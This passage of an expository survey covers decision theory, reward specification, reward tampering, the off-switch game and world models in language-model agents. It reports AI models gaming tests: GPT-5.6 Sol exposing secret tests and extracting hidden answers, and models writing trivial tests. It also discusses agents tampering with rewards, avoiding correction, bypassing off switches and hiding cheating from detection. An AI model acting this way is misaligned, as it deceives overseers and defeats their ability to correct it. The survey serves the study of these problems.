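A causal agent treats the other agent's choice as fixed. If the other agent cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected value of $3q$ and defecting has an expected value of $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$. Defecting is better by $1 + q$ whatever $q$ is, so the causal agent defects.

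An evidential agent also asks what its own choice indicates about the other's. Suppose the two agents are similar, and whichever way one chooses, the other makes the same choice with probability $p$. Cooperating is then worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$. The agent should cooperate if

$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

| Chance of a matching choice | Cooperate | Defect | Evidential choice |
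|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | defect |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 | either |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 | cooperate |
| 100% (exact copy) | 3 | 1 | cooperate |

The threshold applies only if the other agent is equally likely to match either choice. Suppose 90% of agents defect and 10% cooperate, whatever anyone else does. A defector will then match the other agent 90% of the time, but a cooperator only 10% of the time. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.3 and defecting 1.4, so an evidential agent defects. Its decision depends on how much its own choice changes its estimate of the other agent's choice.

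The case for evidential choice is strongest with exact copies. If two agents run the same program on the same inputs, one can't cooperate while the other defects, so either both get 3 or both get 1. A causal agent defects and gets 1, having compared outcomes that can't occur. Defenders of causal decision theory answer that the agent's choice still has no influence on its copy. They argue that whatever the copy does, defecting would have paid more, and that an agent shouldn't give up money just to get evidence of a good outcome it can't affect.

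I find it more useful to treat these as two questions. Someone who designs both agents and wants them to earn as much as possible has a clear reason to make them cooperate. People still dispute whether a single agent already in the game has a reason to cooperate.

### Agents that include themselves in the world

Meulemans and colleagues build their theory of embedded agents on evidential choice. An embedded agent's hypotheses, unlike AIXI's, describe whole universes, including the agent itself. The agent therefore updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations.

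Suppose an agent about to play the prisoner's dilemma considers four possible universes:

| This agent | Other agent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 45% |
| cooperates | defects | 5% |
| defects | cooperates | 5% |
| defects | defects | 45% |

Before it chooses, the agent estimates a 50% chance that the other agent will cooperate. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the two universes in which it defects, and the chance rises to 45/50, or 90%. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. An agent that didn't treat its own action as evidence would keep the estimate at 50%, value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, and defect.

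The framework's main results describe long interactions between such agents. If an embedded agent's hypotheses contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including itself, its predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities of what it will do and observe. This holds even if the other agents are still learning. In repeated games, the agents' behaviour also comes close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it.

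The equilibrium is subjective because convergence makes an agent's predictions accurate about what happens, but not necessarily about what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent that always defects may remain wrong about how others would respond to cooperation. Agents reach the stronger embedded equilibrium, which is based on their true similarities, only under further conditions. The theory therefore shows that cooperation can be stable among embedded agents, but not that they will cooperate.

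The theory also explains why an agent might expect others to resemble it. Like AIXI, the agents in the full framework give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 100 bits to write down, describing a universe with two copies takes those 100 bits plus a short instruction to reuse them, while describing one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 200. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The amount could be very small, though, and the result doesn't show that the chance of a matching choice exceeds 5/7, or any other threshold that would change what the agent does.

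A reflective universal inductor is a predictor designed to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. Its hypotheses can include universes that contain agents using the same predictor, and such a predictor provably exists. This avoids the regress in which each agent's hypotheses have to keep growing to include the other's latest policy.

These results concern ideal agents. As with AIXI, no computer can run the full calculation, and the basic agent plans over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues also define agents that look only a few steps ahead and use their self-model to predict what they will do afterwards, much as MuZero uses a learned value. A robot of this kind could learn that it tends to turn back after setting off towards one person, and lower its estimate of what setting off achieves. The convergence results still describe only the long run, so they don't help in a prisoner's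 dilemma played only once, where the outcome depends on the beliefs the agents start with.

The question matters in practice because many AI agents are copies of the same model. Meulemans and colleagues present their framework as an idealised picture of agents built on models that learn to predict both actions and observations, and they name a shared base model as one source of similarity between agents. If such agents treated their own choices as evidence of what their copies would choose, they might cooperate where separately designed agents wouldn't. This cooperation isn't always good for everyone else. For example, two shops whose pricing agents ran the same model could both charge high prices because each agent reasoned that the other would do the same.

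## Specifying what counts as a good outcome

Winfield's robots predicted where a person was walking to keep her out of a hole. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed that the same kind of prediction can serve other ends. They used a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, but replaced the cups with two buttons. One humanoid robot stood in for the player and walked towards a button without knowing which was correct. A second robot, the assistant, knew the correct button.

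About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the player was heading for and predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It assumed the player would go to whichever button it pointed at. It then scored each robot's predicted position by its distance from the wrong button. The score rose from about 0.08 at the button to almost 1 at a distance of one metre. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that turned these scores into a value for each action.

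| Value of an action | If the player heads for the correct button | If the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Player's score ("ethical") | does nothing | points to the correct button |
| Assistant's own score ("egoistic") | walks to the correct button | walks to the correct button |
| Minus the player's score ("aggressive") | points to the wrong button | does nothing |

All three versions used the same prediction code, and the valuation determined whether the assistant helped or harmed the player. Suppose the player starts towards the correct button half the time. If the assistant could only guess which way the player was going, the ethical version would raise the player's success rate from 50% to 75%, and the aggressive version would lower it to 25%. With perfect predictions, the rates would be 100% and 0%.

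Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately changed the valuation, and concluded that preventing such misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires regulation backed by law. Developers can also give an agent a bad objective by accident, and better predictions then make the agent more effective at pursuing it.

### Can every goal be written as a reward?

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals this is true of.

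They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories of observations and actions, and between lotteries over such histories. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function $u$ over histories. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so an agent might need a complete memory to calculate it. In a Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the latest step, and this requires a fifth condition. Let $t \cdot A$ be the history $A$ with the step $t$ added at the front. Then for any two histories $A$ and $B$

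$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. An extra first step can shrink the difference between two histories but can't reverse it. Rearranging the equation shows that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A)$ is the same whatever history follows $t$. If we call this quantity $r(t)$, then

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented by a discounted sum of rewards exactly when they meet five conditions. The discount factor can vary from step to step.

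Some very simple goals fail the fifth. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two states and two actions, where the agent should take a different action in each state but it doesn't matter which goes where. Suppose the delivery robot stops at two shelves in turn and takes a red or a blue box from each. The customer wants one of each colour. If the reward depends only on the shelf and the colour, then

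$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue})$$

because each side contains the same four rewards. If both good orders are worth 10, the two bad ones add up to 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards makes both good orders better than both bad ones.

The problem disappears if the state includes the colour of the first box, because the designer can then reward the robot for choosing a different colour at the second shelf. But the designer has to notice what the state leaves out. Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in small environments and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or determines that none exists. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no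 single reward that works in both.

Other ways of stating goals also have limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward function, can express tasks like the one with the boxes. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot eventually reaches the counter", can express them too. But when nothing is random, a formula in that language can only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst.

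Safety limits can also break the conditions. Suppose a robot maximises delivery points, with a limit of 5% on its chance of falling. The ramp earns 9 points on average but has a 10% chance of a fall, so the robot takes the corridor, which earns 6. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot makes the trip at all. The ramp then carries only a 5% chance of a fall and earns 4.5 points on average, against 3 for the corridor, so the robot prefers the ramp. Adding the same chance of no trip to both options has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and count such goals as outside the reward hypothesis.

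These results matter when a designer chooses what to include in the state or how to express a limit. For most tasks, though, a suitable reward probably exists, and the difficulty is finding it. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier remark that it is hard to put a number on how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork.

### Scores that come apart from goals

Designers often use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. A common version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

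Suppose the delivery robot has six speed settings. At setting $v$, it earns $10v$ points for deliveries and does damage worth $2v^2$, but the score counts only the deliveries.

| Speed setting | Score | Damage | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 72 | −12 |

A designer who ran trials at settings 1 and 2 would see the score and the true value rise together, and might conclude that the score was a good guide. But a robot that can use all six settings chooses the sixth. If its world model wrongly predicted that it would stall above setting 3, it would choose setting 3 and do 24 points better, so correcting the model would make the result worse.

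The robot's estimate of the score for setting 6 is exactly right, so more data about deliveries wouldn't help. This differs from the optimizer's curse, in which the agent picks options whose values it has overestimated by chance. A quantilizer would limit the harm by searching less hard, but it wouldn't fix how the score is defined.

A proxy can also fail because the agent satisfies it in a way the designer didn't intend. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe a designer who wants a robot to explore, and so rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot can get the full reward by driving in circles.

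### Cheating by current models

In software tasks, passing a set of tests usually serves as a proxy for a working program. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often passed such tests in ways the tasks didn't allow. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

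METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length 50% of the time. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
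| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Somebody had to decide what counted as cheating in these tasks, but an experiment can avoid that judgment by making honest success impossible. In October 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini described ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the written instructions, so that any program that passes must break the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on a version that used repairs to real software. The rate of cheating varied with the prompt and with how much access models had to the tests.

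ImpossibleBench measures how often finished models cheat, but doesn't show how they learned to. The MONA experiments are better evidence about that, because a model given ordinary training in those experiments learned to write trivial tests and then pass them.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI reported related incidents. It would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is a proxy too, so training a model to lower it may produce one that cheats less or one that hides its cheating better.

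### Agents that change their own signals

An agent that maximises a reward signal could do so by taking control of the signal. Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. If the reward is part of what the agent observes, the agent can set it to the maximum of 1 at every step and ignore the task.

Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability $p$, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ from honest work if it does. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Honest work is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent could earn the full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box once

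$$p > p\,\bar r + 1 - p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will choose the box over the work by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it will do so by the time it is 91% sure. If the box does exist, an agent that can explore freely will eventually become that sure. An accurate model of its surroundings won't keep it on the task, though a poor one might for a while.

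An agent with a fixed goal is also vulnerable if the goal refers to its observations, because it can use the box to show itself the observations that count as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions will use the box to make its observations easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't keep using the box, because false observations teach it nothing about the world. They present their results more as arguments than as full proofs. They also argue that if the world can alter the agent's program, a reward-maximising agent with access to the box can behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact.

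Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can corrupt the information that reaches the reward function, as with the delusion box, or it can change the reward function itself. They illustrate the second form with a small grid containing a diamond and two rocks. The designer wants an agent to bring the diamond to a goal area and leave the rocks outside, but has mistakenly rewarded it for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on squares that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

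A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. It observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every simulated future by its current reward function. Changing the reward function then doesn't directly raise a plan's score. But if the agent also foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it has a reason to avoid the user, and it goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues get the intended result by having the agent plan as if its reward function would never change. It then neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and in this grid it ends up collecting the diamond.

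This works only under certain assumptions, including that the agent's reward function doesn't affect anything else in the world. If other agents could read the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### Valuing what the model predicts

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should value the states of the world in its model instead of its observations. It first infers a model from its history, then calculates utility from the states that the model says are likely:

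$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations and actions, and $z$ is a history of the model's internal states, which can include things the agent doesn't currently see.

Suppose the delivery robot can tape a photograph of a delivered parcel over its camera. If it gets 10 for seeing the parcel on the counter, using the photograph is worth 10, while actually taking the parcel up the ramp is worth 9 (leaving out repairs). If it instead gets 10 for the parcel being on the counter, the photograph is worth nothing, because the robot's model predicts that the parcel will still be in the van even though the camera shows a delivery. Hibbard compares this second kind of goal to his concern for his dogs, which he doesn't lose when they are out of sight.

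Hibbard's approach is a good answer to the delusion box, and it makes accurate prediction an advantage, since the robot has to know that the photograph is misleading. But it also makes the robot's values depend on its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who tries to dry his hair with a pistol he mistakes for a hair dryer, and shoots himself. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

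The designer must also define "parcel" and "counter" before the robot learns its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, pictures or other data to match against the structures it learns. Such matching may be difficult for an agent like MuZero, whose hidden states have no set meaning and may contain nothing that corresponds to a parcel.

### Goals that an improved model no longer contains

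Even if an agent's goal matches its model of the world, the match may not last. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The agent can predict better than before, but its goal no longer applies to anything it predicts.

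De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. He proposes translating each state of the new model into a mixture of states of the old one, then applying the old utilities to that mixture. A computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand in the last one on the right. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search produced this translation, with probabilities rounded:

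| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was cell 4 | Utility if the goal was cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end, which seems correct. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third cell. The agent would now go to the fourth cell, which is still next to the right end, but this would be wrong if the designer had meant the third cell from the left. The old goal didn't distinguish the two meanings because both described the same cell in the old model.

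The method used the best result from ten searches even for this small case, and de Blanc says it isn't practical for large models. An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its observations, which keep the same form when its model changes, but then it would have a reason to use the delusion box.

### Learning values from behaviour

If people can't write down what they value, an agent might work it out from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. This is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

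People also make mistakes, so an agent needs a model of how they choose. In a common one, a person choosing between the corridor and the ramp takes the corridor with probability

$$P(\text{corridor}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\beta}}$$

where $d$ is how much more she values the corridor and $\beta$ measures how noisy her choices are. Suppose she takes the corridor 88% of the time.

| Extra value of the corridor, $d$ | Noise, $\beta$ | Chance of taking the corridor |
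|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| −2 | −1 | 88% |

In the last row, she prefers the ramp but tends to choose the opposite of what she prefers. That explanation is far-fetched, but her choices alone don't rule it out, and observing the same choice more times won't help. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because some absurd combinations of values and mistakes are about as simple to describe as the reasonable ones.

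As with the robot, an engineer can't separate her values from her beliefs about the ramp by looking only at her choices. The engineer could try telling her the real chance of a fall and seeing whether she changes her route. Asking her questions and watching her in other situations also helps, as long as the engineer assumes something about how her answers and choices relate to her values.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify how the agent's data relates to the true reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relation from data alone. A rule that assumes people choose roughly rationally wouldn't describe data the agent had tampered with, such as the answers of a user it had manipulated. An agent that wants to learn someone's values also has a reason to make its data more informative. This is usually good, but they note that the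 agent might then interrogate the user by force.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is uncertain about people's values has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without being sure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

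Suppose the robot might rearrange a stockroom overnight. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to the manager and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. The expected value of acting at once is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the manager knows which case applies and always decides correctly, waiting for the manager's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, because the manager will use the switch only when the plan is bad.

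Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and that it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence about values. If the robot regarded being switched off as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

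The main objection is that people make mistakes and the robot's uncertainty may shrink. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. With the original beliefs, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e$$

which exceeds 4 as long as $e$ is below one third. The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot.

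| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, manager never errs | Wait, manager errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0% |

If its manager errs 5% of the time, the robot waits when it is 90% confident but bypasses the switch at 99%. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned all it can from people about their values, it no longer has a reason to defer to them.

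A robot is sometimes right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But bypassing the switch is right only if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that a plan is good, when the real chance is 80%. It bypasses the switch and gets 4 on average, but it would have averaged 7.4 by waiting for the manager, who errs 5% of the time.

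In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less confident gave it more reason to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The original analysis of human error in the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers these assumptions typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then.

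The game also leaves out other ways of learning what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, use that source, and then decide for itself whether to carry out the plan.

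## Whether language-model agents foresee the results of their actions

To decide whether to wait for its manager, the robot in the off-switch game has to predict what the manager will do and value each possible result. Most AI agents now in use are language models that run commands, search the web or operate apps. Their developers usually train them to complete tasks without programming them to predict or value results, so only experiments can show whether they do.

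A language model can serve as an agent's policy, its world model, or both, because choosing an action and predicting its result can each be done by continuing a text. Alibaba's Qwen team studied both uses in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

Suppose an agent needs to free up disk space and could delete a folder. It acts as a policy when it writes the command, and as a world model when it predicts what the computer would print in response, perhaps an error because another program is using the folder. An agent that does both can repeatedly predict the results of several actions, carry out the one with the best predicted result, and compare the real result with the prediction.

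The comparison can also provide a training signal. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, trained an agent that designs molecules and has to predict five properties of each one before submitting it for evaluation. The reward for a step is

$$r = (1-\alpha) \times \text{score} + \alpha \times (1 - \text{prediction error})$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a molecule that scores 0.7 earns 0.74 if the prediction error is 0.1, but only 0.64 if the error is 0.6. The agent therefore gains by predicting accurately. It can also gain by choosing molecules that are easier to predict, since one that scores 0.6 with no prediction error earns 0.68. After 3,000 evaluations, the agent's best molecules averaged 4.39 on the combined score, against 4.21 for the best of six other methods, though the reported margins overlap.

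### Agents with a perfect simulator

An agent could also leave the predictions to a separate simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator to nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Four of the tasks were interactive: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. For these, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so a model could try an action without affecting the real environment, and errors in the simulator couldn't explain a failure.

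The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the models weren't told about the simulator and acted directly. In the second, they could either simulate an action or carry it out at each step. In the third, used only on the interactive tasks, they had to simulate before acting. The table compares the first two conditions, and its last column gives the share of attempts in which the model simulated at least once.

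| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Attempts using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

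Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost eight percentage points. The usage rates are consistent with 684 attempts per model, so the small gains of the two GPT-5 models could easily be luck, but an eight-point fall is unlikely to be. Making the models simulate lowered average performance on every task. In Sokoban, no model solved more than 14% of the levels, although an ordinary search program could have used the same simulator to try pushes until it found a solution.

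The models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine used it in under 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. Average accuracy changed by at most one point. Across all the tasks, the models misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the models can't manage foresight, which they divide into choosing what to simulate, interpreting the result, and deciding when to act on it. On the interactive tasks, models often responded to a simulation by planning again, or got stuck repeating actions. On the picture questions, their vague requests produced ambiguous images, which made their reasoning more confused. They also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured, so a plausible image could make a wrong guess seem right. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

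This diagnosis is less certain than the success rates, because another language model, GPT-4o, helped classify the causes. Models that simulated more often also failed more often, but hard puzzles could cause both.

Newer models have superseded all nine, and the study left out Claude and Gemini because of their cost. The safety-veto tests described earlier used newer models, but those agents made their own predictions, so the tests don't show what a newer model would do with a perfect simulator.

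### What a simulator needs to know

Outside a test, there is often no exact copy of the system an agent acts on. A company can't duplicate millions of private records each time it needs to test what would happen if an agent deleted some. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, instead had a language model simulate the results. They compared a simulator that worked from a single prompt with one that could look up information in the real system without changing it and run short programs on what it found. An agent drafted one or more plans in simulation, then carried out the most promising one.

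When GPT-5.4 simulated a single plan, agents completed 5% of a set of customer-service tasks for a shop if the simulator worked from a fixed prompt, and 49% if it could look up information. With 16 plans to choose from, they completed 11% and 77%. The difference averaged 40 percentage points across all the tests. Much of it therefore came from information the first simulator lacked, though the second simulator's short programs also helped by reproducing long outputs exactly.

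Looking things up one at a time can take far fewer reads than choosing every read in advance, an advantage that a longer prompt can't easily match. Suppose a customer's record points to an account, the account points to a policy, and the policy points to the exception that decides what happens. If there are ten possibilities at each of these three steps, the second simulator follows the chain in four reads. A simulator that must choose all its reads in advance has to allow for 1,000 possible chains. Li and colleagues prove that it needs at least $(1 - \delta - 1/\beta) \times 1{,}000$ reads, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error and $\beta$ is the length of the answer in bits. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a ten-bit answer, it needs at least 800 reads.

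The Qwen team asked newer models to predict the results of real agents' actions, and a language model graded the predictions against what happened. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3, Claude Opus 4.6 57.8 and the later Claude Opus 4.8 56.6, so newer models don't always predict better. The team's own largest model, which it had trained for this task, averaged 58.7. That is less than half a point above GPT-5.4 on a test the team designed, though the team calls the improvement significant. Every model did worst at predicting the results of web searches, where the best score was 37.8, because the web keeps changing.

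### Training agents to predict

Better predictions help an agent only if they improve its actions. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the researchers trained a smaller model to predict what an environment would return after a single action. The model used no tools during this training. They then tested it as an agent without further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On a test of everyday digital tasks unlike anything in the prediction training, its score rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

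The researchers also looked for explicit predictions in the model's written reasoning on Terminal-Bench and compared them with what happened next. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it. In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the address, so the model kept changing routes until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the address first, added the address to the list of known recipients, and completed the task.

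These percentages cover only turns in which the model wrote down a prediction, so they don't measure how often it looked ahead. The baseline was the same model without the extra training, so some of the improvement may have come from better general reasoning and knowledge of commands, which practice at predicting also exercises.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a better control. The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters to predict the next description in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text. They used another model to convert the prediction and the real description into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and gave a reward of 1 if the lists were close enough and 0 otherwise. The control used the same data and amount of training, but rewarded only the correct format.

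| Training | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| Reward for format only | 15.1% |
| Reproducing the exact wording of the next description | 2.8% |
| Reward for predicting its meaning | 32.6% |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0% |
| Reward for predicting, then for completing tasks | 87.9% |

Learning to predict more than doubled the success rate, and the control shows that little of this gain came from practice with the format. The share of invalid or wasteful actions fell from 59% to 39%. But rewarding completed tasks helped far more, and learning to predict first raised the success rate by only another 6.9 points. Training the model to reproduce the exact wording of the descriptions made it worse than no training, perhaps because it learned the wording at the expense of more useful abilities.

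Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained both abilities at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning already records what follows each action, but uses the record only to work out which actions earned rewards. They added a second term to the training loss that penalises bad predictions of the next observation:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{actions}} + \lambda\, \text{loss}_{\text{predictions}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\text{average reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}}$$

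If a group of attempts earns 70% of the possible reward, $\lambda$ is 0.3, and if every attempt succeeds it is 0, so the agent learns most about its surroundings on tasks it can't yet do. The method also gives little weight to unpredictable text, such as random product codes, for much the same reason that LeCun wants models to ignore flickering lights.

With a common reinforcement learning algorithm, learning to predict the results of actions raised success on ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 77.6% to 80.6% for one with seven billion. With a stronger algorithm, the gains were 2.8 and 1.0 percentage points. The trained agents don't explicitly simulate outcomes when they act. They may predict them internally, as the Sokoban network did, but we can't tell from the success rates, because learning to predict may just have produced a better policy.

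A language model can also replace the environment in which another agent trains, as the world model does for a Dreamer agent. The Qwen team had its largest model invent fictional worlds for a search agent, including one in which 430 people had moved to Mars. The agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts existed only in the simulation. This training raised its score on a test of real web searches from 34.0 to 50.3, while the same number of training steps with a live search engine raised it to 45.6. The simulator was instructed to give incomplete answers in its search results, and the agent learned to open more pages. In a similar experiment with software tools, training raised the score on one test from 32.4 to 36.1 when the simulator had such instructions, but lowered it to 31.5 when it didn't.

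### Predicting the results of experiments

Foresight should be especially useful when trying an action takes a long time. An agent that develops machine-learning programs, for example, has to run each one to find out how good it is, and a run can take hours. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 497,000 recorded runs to predict what a program would print, including error messages, training logs and its final score.

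On 1,700 new programs, 77.9% of the trained model's predictions matched the real output, as judged by another language model. The rate was 41.1% for a much larger model without this training, and 28.0% for copying the output of the most similar recorded program. But the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the recorded ones. On three tasks left out of the training, the trained model's rate dropped to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the larger model. The trained model was weakest at recognising programs that would run out of time.

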